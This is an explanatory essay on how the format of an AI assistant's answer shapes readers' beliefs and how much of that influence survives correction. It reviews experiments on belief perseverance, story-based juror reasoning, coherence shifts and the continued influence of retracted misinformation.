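# How the form of an AI answer affects what people believe and whether correction works

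## Forms of answer and what it means to undo a belief

An AI assistant can answer the same question with a list of sources, a one-word verdict, a probability, or an explanation that runs from causes to effects. Some of these answers are wrong, and sometimes the reader finds out. Psychologists have long known that people often keep relying on information after they have read and accepted its correction, which they call the continued influence effect. Economists have since studied this in experiments that pay participants for accurate beliefs. Researchers who study AI have run many experiments on how much an AI's answer changes people's beliefs, but far fewer that then correct the answer and measure how much of the change remains.

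### One question, four answers

Suppose the tap water in a town has begun to taste odd, and a resident asks an assistant why.

A ranked list might include a notice from the water company about chlorine, a newspaper report on algae in the reservoir and a plumber's page on old copper pipes. The resident sees several possible causes and the source of each, but no conclusion. The resident has to open the sources, compare them and decide which cause is most likely, though the order of the list may influence that decision.

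A bare verdict, such as "It's the chlorine," takes a second to read but gives no reasons, no rival causes and no hint of how often the assistant gets such things wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the message) that if readers don't know how often a system gives a verdict when it is true, and how often when it is false, there is no single correct amount by which to change their belief.

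A calibrated probability, such as "There is a 70% chance that extra chlorine is the cause," supplies part of what is missing. Calibration means that about 70% of the claims given this number prove right. The resident cannot check this from one answer, because it takes many answers to measure. The resident also still does not know why chlorine is the likely cause.

A causal narrative explains why something happened. For example, heavy rain washed leaves and soil into the reservoir, the treatment plant raised its chlorine dose in response, and the chlorine reacted with the plant matter to form products that taste medicinal. The resident can now check whether it rained and predict that the taste should fade in dry weather. But the narrative leaves out other possible causes and any probabilities. If three links in a chain are independent and each is 80% likely, the whole chain is only about 51%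 likely, and readers can't see that from a fluent paragraph.

A story describes a particular case, often with approval or disapproval, and need not explain anything. For example, a neighbour's account of a revolting cup of tea is a story about the water. Real answers mix all of these forms, which is one reason their effects are hard to separate.

### Measuring a belief three times

Take the resident's belief that chlorine is the cause, on a scale from 0 to 100. Call it b0 before the answer, b1 after it and b2 after a correction, and call c the belief of comparable people who never saw the answer. Then:

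- shift = b1 − b0
- residue = b2 − c
- reversal share = (b1 − b2) / (b1 − b0)

Suppose belief starts at 40, rises to 75 after the answer and falls to 47 after the correction, while people who never saw the answer stay at 40. The shift is 35 points and the residue is 7. The correction removed 28 of the 35 points, so the reversal share is 0.8. This share is unstable when the shift is small, because the shift is its denominator, and it exceeds 1 when a correction pushes belief below its starting point.

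An answer that shifts beliefs a lot can leave less of an effect after correction than one that shifts them modestly. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Answer | Before | After answer | After correction | Shift | Residue | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 75 | 47 | 35 | 7 | 0.80 |
| B | 40 | 85 | 42 | 45 | 2 | 0.96 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 12 | 0.40 |

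B shifts beliefs the most right after the answer and C the least, but after correction C leaves the most error and B the least. Which ranking matters depends on how many readers see a correction. If a fraction q of them do, the average error left in the population is (1 − q) × shift + q × residue. With half the readers corrected, B leaves 23.5 points and C leaves 16. With nine in ten corrected, B leaves 6.3 and C leaves 12.8. The two are equal when corrections reach about 71% of readers, and corrections of everyday AI answers surely reach far fewer than that.

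Confidence has to be measured separately from belief. Two residents may both put chlorine at 75, one after reading the plant's records and the other on a hunch. If each also rates how sure they are before and after the AI's answer, the change in confidence is the second rating minus the first. Some studies combine belief and confidence in one measure. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, define the strength of a belief as its distance from the midpoint of the scale, so a reader who goes from 40 to 60 has changed sides without any change in strength. To measure shift, they take the change in belief described above and multiply it by +1 if the AI argued for the claim and by −1 if it argued against, so that positive numbers always mean movement towards the AI's position.

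Studies of advice use a fourth measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves. If the assistant's figure is 90 and the reader moves from 40 to 75, the weight is 35/50, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means the reader adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the distance when the adviser was described in a way that suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates would mean moving 50%.

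The same average can reflect very different behaviour. A mean of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way towards the advice, or from four people in ten adopting it in full while six ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* examines this problem for advice from machines. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern between these two in a pension experiment with 400 South Korean employees. About a fifth of participants left their portfolio alone after seeing an AI's recommendation, and those who revised it made about half of the suggested change. The measure is also poorly suited to comparing forms of answer because it needs a number to move towards, and a ranked list or a causal narrative usually has none.

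### What a retraction should do to a belief

Some standard is necessary for saying that a reader has kept too much. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, gives one, and it is simplest in odds. A belief of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of meeting that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of meeting it if the claim is false:

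odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader whose belief in a claim rises from 40% to 75% after reading an answer has moved from odds of 2/3 to odds of 3, and so has treated the answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the reader then learns that the answer carried no information, they should divide their odds by 4.5 and return to 40%. A reader who drops only to 47% has divided their odds by about 3.4.

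*Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) reports an experiment in which this benchmark holds exactly. A computer put a "truth ball", yellow or blue with equal chance, into a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants saw the colours of balls drawn from the box with replacement and stated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5 and should raise a 50% belief to 60%. Later in the round, the computer sometimes picked one of the earlier draws at random and disclosed whether it had been noise. Because the pick did not depend on whether the draw was noise, learning that it was should return belief to exactly what it would have been without that draw.

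In an experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, participants who saw draws of coloured balls changed their beliefs about 50% less when a draw was retracted than when they saw a new draw of the opposite colour, although both carry the same information. The researchers favour the explanation that retractions are more complex to process, because a retraction is informative only through the evidence it cancels, so people have to reason back through what they saw earlier. Responses after retractions were also slower, less accurate and more variable, as this explanation predicts. The experiment involved no story or persuasive voice, so retracted information can keep some of its influence even without them.

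Outside such a laboratory, a residue can be reasonable. If checkers withdraw only bad evidence, each withdrawal is a slight reason to trust the evidence they leave in place. Readers may also doubt the correction. Suppose the resident thinks there is an 80% chance that the correction is right, in which case belief should be 40, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, in which case belief should be 75. The resident's belief should then be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 75 = 47, which leaves the same 7-point residue as in the first example without any error in reasoning. An experimenter who wants to call a residue a mistake therefore has to make sure that participants believe the correction.

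### Retraction, refutation, replacement

Corrections differ in what they contain. A retraction states only that the earlier answer was wrong or irrelevant. A refutation gives reasons, such as plant records showing that the chlorine dose never changed. A replacement offers another explanation for what the withdrawn answer had explained, for instance that algae in the reservoir are producing the taste.

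Published work does not use these terms consistently. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* uses "refutation" for a correction that also provides an alternative explanation. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) advises against simple retractions and recommends filling the causal gap with an alternative no more complex than the original. Experiments can test the effect of the alternative separately. In one reported in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, participants answered six questions after a correction. Those who had received an alternative cited the false detail, a minivan, 0.72 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for those who had not.

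Only a pure retraction should return a belief to its starting point. A refutation takes away the old evidence and adds new evidence against the claim. If the unchanged dosing records are four times as likely when chlorine is not to blame as when it is, the resident should divide the odds by 4.5 to undo the answer, then by 4 to account for the records. That gives odds of 0.17, or a belief of about 14%, well below the original 40%. A replacement has a similar effect, because once algae account for the taste there is less reason to suspect chlorine.

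So a resident whose belief ends at 20 after a refutation looks thoroughly corrected compared with the starting belief, but is still 6 points too high. Those 6 points can be seen only by giving the same dosing records to people who never read the answer and finding that they end at 14. The usual design doesn't include this group. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes a control group that reads the same material without the false information or any correction. That comparison suits a retraction, but after a refutation it will understate the answer's remaining effect and may miss it altogether.

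A dispute over corrections of false scientific claims shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín found an average effect close to zero (d = 0.11, in standard deviations). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure pooled the fall in belief after a correction with the false belief that remained, entered with a minus sign. In the water example, that would mean averaging a fall of 28 points with a remaining belief of −7 to get 10.5, which describes neither. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections outweigh misinformation, and put the effect of correction alone at d = 0.39. They also gave a practical reason for pooling, which was that only 28% of the experiments had reported both quantities,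 while 45% had measured only the fall in belief and 27% only the remaining belief. The objection seems right for judging forms of answer, since a form may do well on one quantity and badly on the other.

A high reversal share can also be a drawback, because a form of answer that makes false beliefs easy to undo may make true ones just as easy to undo. Suppose chlorine really is the cause, and a confident neighbour wrongly tells the resident that it isn't. Under answer B in the table, belief in the truth drops from 85 to 42; under answer C it drops from 60 to 52. Wu and colleagues cite work by Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations lowered people's belief in accurate information. Ideally, readers would accept good corrections and resist bad ones, and an experiment can find a form of answer that achieves this only if some of the corrections it tests are mistaken.

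### Form, length and content

A causal narrative is nearly always longer than a verdict. It also contains more facts, and usually different ones. If it changes people's beliefs more than a verdict does, any of these differences could be the reason.

Wu and colleagues measured how much detail alone changes beliefs. Their 304 participants rated claims before and after reading AI responses, some with one citation and one key fact, others with at least two of each and at least two statistics. The more detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI on a 100-point scale. Choi and colleagues kept the recommendation fixed and added only a short paragraph explaining the logic of the suggested portfolio, which made no detectable difference to what people chose. Additional evidence may persuade people where the mere presence of reasons does not, but this is a guess because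 the tasks were so different. Wu's participants checked facts and weighed opinions, while Choi's divided up a hypothetical pension.

An experimenter can match the forms for length and build each from the same set of facts, but the match will never be complete. The narrative is a narrative partly because it includes the claim that rain led to a higher chlorine dose, which a bare "70%" cannot convey.

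As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have presented the same answer as a list, a probability and a causal narrative and then corrected it. Several come close. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compared a belief-updating task framed as a story with the standard version about urns, and participants who got the story strayed further from the Bayesian benchmark. Wu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each varied how an AI presented its answer but did not then correct it. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021), Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues ran four experiments that varied the form of the correction rather than the form of the misinformation.

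*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) is the closest study. Participants judged hypothetical companies after seeing an analyst's one-line recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism, and then learned for certain whether the analyst had been talking about a different company. If so, nothing they had read was relevant, and it should have had no remaining effect on their judgments, whatever its form. Participants reported their confidence separately. The false stories had a larger remaining effect than the bare recommendations. But the recommendations came from an analyst, not an AI system, the stories gave an opinion of a company without having to explain any event, and no participant saw a list or a probability.

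## Jurors and firefighters: coherent accounts and beliefs that outlive their evidence

Decades before Musolff and colleagues ran their experiment, psychologists had proposed a reason why people might keep believing a false story after it is retracted. People fit what they learn into an account of why things happened, and that account can still seem true after the evidence that suggested it has been discredited. Experiments with mock jurors show how people form such accounts and how sure of them they become, while experiments with invented case studies of firefighters show how much of these accounts people still believe after a retraction.

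### The same evidence in two orders

Witnesses at a trial testify one at a time, each about the part they know, so jurors rarely hear events in the order they happened. Pennington and Hastie tested whether the order matters when the evidence stays the same (*Explanation-Based Decision Making*, 1987).

Their 130 college students listened to a taped summary of a real murder trial, Commonwealth v. Johnson, with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, the order in which the events had occurred, or in witness order, the order of testimony in the original trial. After hearing the judge's instructions, the students chose between guilty of murder and not guilty. The table gives the share who chose guilty.

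| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order gained the prosecution about 22 points and the defence about 26, averaged over the order the other side used. With some 32 jurors in each cell, any one percentage could be off by about 17 points, but the gap between 31% and 78% is far too large for chance. All jurors heard the same facts at the same length, whereas most comparisons between forms of answer vary the content or length along with the form.

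Jurors who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than jurors who heard one side or neither that way, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and they report the direction of the difference but not its size. Hearing both sides in story order raised confidence without moving the group towards either verdict, since the conviction rate was almost the same when both sides were in story order (59%) as when neither was (63%).

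In later experiments the same two researchers found that jurors remembered the evidence equally well whatever its order, so better memory can't explain the effect. Jurors who gave one overall judgment at the end behaved as if they had built a story, while those who judged after every block of evidence behaved more as if they were keeping a running average.

### The story model

Pennington and Hastie's story model describes a juror's work in three stages. The juror first builds a story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and the expectation that a complete story has a triggering event, a goal, actions, and their consequences. The juror fills any gaps in the testimony by inference. Next the juror learns from the judge what each verdict requires. Finally the juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story, deciding, for instance, whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable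 to escape", as the law of self-defence requires. If the story doesn't establish every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

In this model, confidence depends on how coherent the story is, whether a rival story is equally coherent, and how well the story fits the verdict. A story is coherent if it is complete, free of contradictions and plausible. The model departs from probability theory by requiring completeness. A juror who infers a motive that no witness mentioned has a fuller story and should, according to the model, feel surer of it. But each added claim makes the whole story less likely to be true, as with the chain of causes behind the odd-tasting water.

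The confidence ratings fit the model's account of rival stories less well. Under the model, two good stories create uncertainty, so jurors who heard both sides in story order should have been the least sure, but they were the most sure. Pennington and Hastie take this as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters, but a simpler explanation may be that a well-ordered case is easier to follow and people mistake that ease for certainty.

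Earlier studies had linked stories to verdicts. In interviews, mock jurors summarised the evidence as narratives, not as lists of points for and against. Jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories but understood the legal categories the same way. In a memory test, jurors were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard. These findings did not rule out that jurors decide first and make up the story afterwards. The order experiment makes that unlikely, because changing how easy each story was to build changed the verdicts.

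Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports that 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's. A weak defence story seemed to do slightly worse than no defence story, with conviction rates of 48 to 54% against 42 to 45%, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Hastie also speculates that Black and white Americans judged the O. J. Simpson trial differently partly because people who had met or heard of many cases of police misconduct could more easily build a story in which a detective planted evidence.

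People also differ in how much they check the story they have built. *How Do People Know?* (Kuhn, 2001) contrasts jurors who weigh their theory against the evidence with "satisficers", who settle for an account that seems good enough. Satisficers more often chose extreme verdicts, and a juror's reasoning was similar across two unrelated trials.

### Re-rating the evidence to fit the conclusion

In the story model, evidence leads to a story and the story to a verdict. The emerging verdict can also influence how people see the evidence. Holyoak and Simon showed this with an invented lawsuit in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). An investor, Smith, posts a damning message online about a software company, Quest. Quest's share price collapses, and it goes bankrupt and sues Smith for libel. The two sides disagree on six points, such as whether the message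 or bad management caused the collapse, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

Before learning about the lawsuit, the 54 students in the first experiment rated the issues it raised as separate questions about unrelated companies and policies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon turned the ratings into a score from −5, fully on Smith's side, to 5, fully on Quest's. They excluded six students who changed sides partway through. Of the remaining 48, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters rated their confidence 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

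At the start the two groups barely differed, with average scores of 0.37 for those who would later choose Quest and −0.20 for those who would choose Smith. Afterwards the scores were 1.42 and −1.56, and views on all six points had moved towards the verdict. Before the case, people's views on the points were mostly unrelated. Only 2 of the 21 correlations among the points and the verdict were reliably positive, compared with 20 afterwards. Psychologists call such changes coherence shifts.

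Holyoak and Simon tested whether students had shifted their ratings of the evidence only to justify a verdict after committing to it. They told some students to hold off on a verdict until they had heard from another judge, and asked them only which way they were leaning. These students had already shifted their ratings by about as much as they ever would. Confidence kept rising, from 3.36 to 3.91, after the ratings had stopped changing and without any new information.

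A small network shows how this could happen. Take four propositions: the message caused the collapse, the Internet is like a newspaper, the Internet is like a telephone system, and Quest should win. The claim about the message and the newspaper analogy both support a win for Quest. The telephone analogy conflicts with a win for Quest and with the newspaper analogy. Let each proposition's rating equal its own evidence, plus a fraction w of the rating of everything that supports it, minus the same fraction of the rating of everything that conflicts with it. Suppose there is evidence of strength 2 that the message caused the collapse and evidence of strength 1 for each analogy:

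- message = 2 + w × Quest
- newspaper = 1 + w × (Quest − telephone)
- telephone = 1 − w × (Quest + newspaper)
- Quest = w × (message + newspaper − telephone)

Ratings stay between −5 and 5. They all start at zero, and applying the rules repeatedly changes them until they settle. If the evidence about the message is then withdrawn, the 2 becomes 0 and the ratings settle again, starting from their previous values. These numbers are invented, and the rules are simpler than the models that researchers run on computers.

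| | Never had the evidence | Evidence in place | Evidence withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak links (w = 0.3)** | | | |
| Message caused collapse | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Like a newspaper | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Like a telephone system | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Quest should win | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Strong links (w = 0.6)** | | | |
| Message caused collapse | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Like a newspaper | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Like a telephone system | 0.6 | −5 | −5 |
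| Quest should win | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With weak links, evidence about the message makes the Internet seem more like a newspaper, although the two questions are unrelated. This effect disappears when the evidence is removed. With strong links, the evidence shifts the whole network to one side, and the network stays there after the evidence is removed. The claim that the message caused the collapse keeps a rating of 3, supported only by the verdict, which the analogies keep in place. Retracting one piece of evidence may therefore not be enough to correct a tightly connected account.

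The strong network may also explain why students split almost evenly and still felt sure. When the two sides are balanced, a slight initial lean is enough to push the ratings to an extreme. The only earlier question that predicted the verdict was whether the law should regulate communication on the Internet. Students who later chose Quest had rated that proposal 1.96 on average, and those who later chose Smith had rated it −1.09.

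Other results fit the network picture. Simon et al. (2004) report that when Holyoak and Simon gave participants different information on one disputed point, ratings of points with little or no connection to it also changed. Simon et al. (2008) list tasks outside the courtroom in which coherence shifts have appeared, including analogies, social reasoning and applying rules to ambiguous situations. In a second experiment with 19 students, Holyoak and Simon found signs that people also misremember their initial views. A week after their verdicts, students who had sided with Smith recalled an initial score of −1.32, when it had been −0.30. Those who had sided with Quest remembered theirs almost exactly, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

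None of these students learned that some of their evidence was false, so the experiments show how beliefs come to support one another but not whether they resist correction. People can change their minds, though, and *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found that when participants changed the decision they preferred, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. People seem to keep their beliefs coherent when they switch sides, so a correction that offers an alternative account may work better than one that only discredits evidence.

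### Two invented firefighters

Belief perseverance is the survival of a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard demonstrated it in 1975. They asked students to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. They later explained that the scores were false, and the students accepted this. Yet students who had been given high scores still rated their own ability higher and predicted better future results than students who had been given low ones. Observers who had watched both the scoring and the explanation made the same error.

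This kind of explanation, given to people deceived in an experiment, is called a debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that researchers have seldom checked whether debriefing fully undoes the deception. In their study, some participants still endorsed false details about a video around a week after being debriefed.

A score on a test of sensitivity to others concerns people's view of themselves, which they may have reasons to protect. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) used a question in which their students had no stake, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. Each student read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, including their answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risk, and half that the successful one preferred caution.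 Every student who read the cases then wrote a page explaining the relationship.

Two-thirds of these students next read a debriefing, which explained that the experimenters had made up information to suggest one relationship to some students and the opposite to others, and did not know the true relationship. The students then estimated what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. The difference between the two estimates, from −100 to 100, measured how strongly they thought risk-taking predicted success. They also predicted how four new trainees would do and how firefighters would answer five new dilemmas. The experiment had 70 students, including a control group of ten who read no cases.

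| | Risk helps, no debriefing | Risk helps, debriefed | Risk harms, no debriefing | Risk harms, debriefed | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived validity of risk-taking (−100 to 100) | 51.8 | 36.0 | −14.2 | −1.3 | 25.5 |
| Predictions for new trainees (−4 to 4) | 1.4 | 1.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Predictions for new dilemmas (−100 to 100) | 41.8 | 31.7 | −10.9 | −5.5 | 19.4 |
| Students | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

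Without a debriefing, the students who had read opposite cases differed by 66.0 points in perceived validity. After a debriefing they differed by 37.3 points, so about 57% of the gap remained. On each of the other two measures, about 71% of the gap remained.

The controls, who saw no cases, already thought that risk-takers made better firefighters, scoring 25.5 on a scale where 0 means no relationship. After the retraction, the "risk helps" group was still 10.5 points above the controls, so the retraction had removed about 60% of the shift. The "risk harms" group was still 26.8 points below the controls, so the retraction had removed only about a third. That group ended at −1.3 and would look fully corrected without the controls for comparison.

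Students who had all learned that their cases were fictitious still held different beliefs depending on which case they had read, and the gap was much too large to be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues write that the students' theories survived "virtually intact", because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. That is too strong, because the averages fell by between 29% and 43%, and with only ten students in each group that received no debriefing, a real drop could easily have failed to reach significance.

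In interviews afterwards, all the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. They still thought the relationship they had explained was true, even though the cases had been discredited. One "risk helps" student warned the experimenters that nobody could be persuaded of the opposite.

### Is explaining the cause?

Every student who read the cases in the first experiment also wrote an explanation, so that experiment couldn't show whether writing one made a difference. In the second experiment, sixty students, ten to a group, read the same cases. Some received no debriefing and wrote nothing, some received a debriefing and wrote nothing, and some wrote an explanation before the debriefing. The table gives the gap between the "risk helps" and "risk harms" groups on each measure, and its size relative to the gap among students who received no debriefing.

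| | No debriefing, nothing written | Debriefed, nothing written | Debriefed after writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived validity | 111.4 | 53.5 (48%) | 74.3 (67%) |
| New trainees | 5.2 | 0.8 (15%) | 3.8 (73%) |
| New dilemmas | 80.6 | 36.0 (45%) | 67.6 (84%) |

On all three measures, more of the gap remained among the students who had written an explanation. The difference was statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues combined the measures, but not on perceived validity alone. On that measure, the debriefed "risk helps" students scored 39.0 if they had written an explanation and 39.5 if they had not, so the whole effect came from the "risk harms" students.

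The design also lacks a group that wrote an explanation and received no debriefing. Without one, we can't tell whether writing the explanation made the belief stronger to begin with (a larger shift), harder to remove (a smaller reversal share), or both. The residue was larger in any case, but the two effects would need different remedies.

Anderson and colleagues propose that a causal account becomes independent of the data that prompted it. People build the account to fit the outcome they have seen, and it then gives them a reason to expect that outcome that does not rely on the data. Students in the "risk helps" group often described a bold firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a cautious colleague stands by. Those in the "risk harms" group described a calm professional who weighs the dangers and a reckless trainee who rushes in and endangers everyone. Neither scene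 depends on the two case studies, so a debriefing about the case studies gives no reason to doubt it. In the first experiment, students who had written a general principle kept more of their belief than those who had only restated what the two firefighters chose. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

Holding on to such an account is sometimes reasonable. The students may have thought of a real consideration for the first time while writing, and a fictitious case can draw attention to a true cause. But the experimenters had assigned each student a side at random, and risk-taking cannot both help and harm on balance. Students who took the debriefing fully into account would have realised that their reasons favoured one side because they had been assigned to argue it, and would have looked for reasons on the other.

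Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff objected in 1985 that instructions to explain often had no detectable effect on perseverance. In their own experiments, false feedback still influenced participants who had been warned beforehand that it would be false. If a warning beforehand fails in much the same way as a retraction afterwards, perseverance can't depend entirely on an explanation that people build while they still believe the information.

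The second firefighter experiment partly supports the objection, because students who wrote nothing also kept a significant part of their belief. Defenders of the explanation account can reply that people explain things without being asked. Pennington and Hastie's jurors built stories spontaneously, and if the firefighter students did too, an instruction to explain would add little. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because the account fits the results whether or not the instruction has an effect. Experiments that vary the explanation in some other way provide better evidence.

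Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who explained how an event might happen in someone's life then thought it more likely. Anderson and Kellam (1992), in *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, produced beliefs about firefighters the same way, by asking students to explain a purely hypothetical relationship. Explaining something can therefore create a belief without evidence, which makes it less surprising that an explanation can also preserve a belief after its evidence is gone.

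Another way to test the explanation account is to vary how easily people can explain the evidence. In *Abstract and concrete data in the perseverance of social theories* (1983), Craig Anderson compared case histories of individual firefighters with statistical summaries of many. Cases are weaker evidence, but people can readily picture what the firefighters did and why. Beliefs based on the cases survived the debriefing better and were still detectable a week later. This supports the explanation account, though cases are also more vivid and easier to remember than statistics, and either property could have contributed.

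### Explaining the opposite

Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, propose that people believe whichever side they can more readily produce causal arguments for. On this view, a debriefing discredits the cases but leaves the arguments, all of which favour one side. The obvious treatment is to supply arguments for the other side.

Anderson and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce perseverance at the end of the firefighter paper. People could think up reasons for both relationships before seeing any data, or explain the opposite relationship after the debriefing. Anderson tested both methods in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, and both reduced perseverance. In *Effects of explanation and counterexplanation on the development and use of social theories* (1986), Anderson and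 Elizabeth Sechler used hypothetical relationships. Students who explained why one relationship might hold came to believe in it, and explaining the opposite relationship in writing removed that bias.

The algae in the water example were a replacement, whereas a counterexplanation would explain why extra chlorine might not change the taste. A counterexplanation needs no new facts, so a person can produce one even when nobody knows the true cause. For the same reason, producing one doesn't show whether the original belief is true. If risk-taking does help firefighters, a student who writes a persuasive case for caution may end up further from the truth.

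*Attenuation of Belief Perseverance in a Covariation Judgment Task* (Vallee-Tourangeau and Baker, 1993) used a different kind of evidence, and its results suggest that the mere presence of an alternative matters. Twelve students followed teams of astronomers and predicted, trial by trial, whether a comet would be detected. In the first half, a comet usually appeared when a certain team was present. In the second half the relationship reversed, and the team failed on 10 of the 12 occasions when it was present. Some teams' failures came together with an alternative, such as another team that now signalled the comet, while other teams' failures did not.

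The students noticed the reversal about equally well in every condition and lowered their ratings of the teams accordingly, but their predictions did not always change. Without an alternative, they still predicted the comet more than 75% of the time when the old team was present. The experiment had only 12 students and did not involve a retraction. Still, it suggests that a single rating may not be enough to measure a correction's effect, since people may report an updated belief and keep acting on the old one. Similarly, in the continued influence effect, people accept a correction but go on using the corrected information.

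### Writing an explanation and reading one

The students in the firefighter experiments wrote their own explanations, whereas people who ask an AI assistant a question usually read one. There are reasons to expect reading to have a weaker effect. Writers choose arguments that convince them and fit what they already believe. They also put in effort and have nobody else to blame if the argument turns out to be bad. A reader who learns that an assistant was wrong can throw out the explanation along with the rest of the answer, because the assistant wrote both.

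Other considerations point the other way. An assistant can fluently explain a mechanism to people who would never have thought of one, and the second firefighter experiment suggests that some people come up with little explanation unless asked. Reading also involves some active thought. The mock jurors wrote nothing, but the order in which they heard other people's sentences changed their verdicts, apparently because they were building stories as they listened. The participants in the experiment by Musolff and colleagues also only read the false stories, and those stories continued to influence them.

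The kind of explanation may matter more than who wrote it. The students whose beliefs lasted longest in the first firefighter experiment had appealed to a general principle that they could accept without the cases. An AI's answer about the water might rest on a particular claim, such as that the plant raised its chlorine dose on Tuesday. If the plant's records show that it didn't, the explanation fails. Or the answer might rest on a general mechanism, such as that chlorine reacts with plant matter to produce a medicinal taste. That mechanism is real even if the claim about Tuesday is false. A resident could fairly conclude that chlorine is still a possible cause, but could easily go too far and conclude that it is still the likely one.

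A direct test would have some participants write explanations and others read them, while a third group saw the evidence with no explanation. Researchers would then retract the evidence for half of each group and leave the other half uncorrected, a comparison the second firefighter experiment left out. They could then measure how writers and readers differ in the shift and, separately, in the reversal share.

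## The warehouse fire: retracting a cause with and without a replacement

People who follow breaking news, unlike the firefighter students, piece together an explanation from other people's reports, some of which turn out to be false. Johnson and Seifert tested how such readers treat a cause that investigators later withdraw, in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) and *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993). Their 1994 journal article on this work became the standard citation for the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information even though they remember its retraction.

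The continued influence effect is the influence a false claim still has after it is retracted, measured against people who never had the information. It is closely related to belief perseverance, but researchers usually look at the conclusions readers draw about an event and seldom ask outright whether they still believe the false claim.

### Thirteen messages about a fire

Johnson and Seifert adapted a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used in 1988. Students read a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, without turning back. In the story, a fire breaks out at a stationery warehouse, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator then reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Further messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes.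 In a second message, the investigator reports that the closet had been empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. Ten of its questions called for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse the owner's claim. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored flammable materials.

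In the 1992 experiment, 64 students read one of three versions of the story. One group read the paint message and learned on the next page that the closet was empty. A second group learned this six pages later, and a third never read about paint in the closet. On average, the first group gave 4.0 answers that fitted the paint theory, the second 3.5 and the third 1.3. More than nine in ten of the corrected students recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same without those who didn't.

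Students who got the immediate correction already knew that the closet was empty when they read about the smoke, the explosions and the fumes, but they still used the paint and cylinders to explain them. Psychologists had suspected that people draw conclusions from a false report while they still believe it, and later fail to find and remove them all. This result counts against that explanation, because these students had almost no such conclusions to remove.

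### A mention, a cause and a replacement

Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested whether the paint came to mind simply because the students had read about it. One group read a version in which a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Four-fifths of that group could later say what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint theory. Students who read about paint in the closet averaged 3.88 without a correction and 3.40 with one. With the shop group as the baseline, the correction removed about 17% of the increase in such answers.

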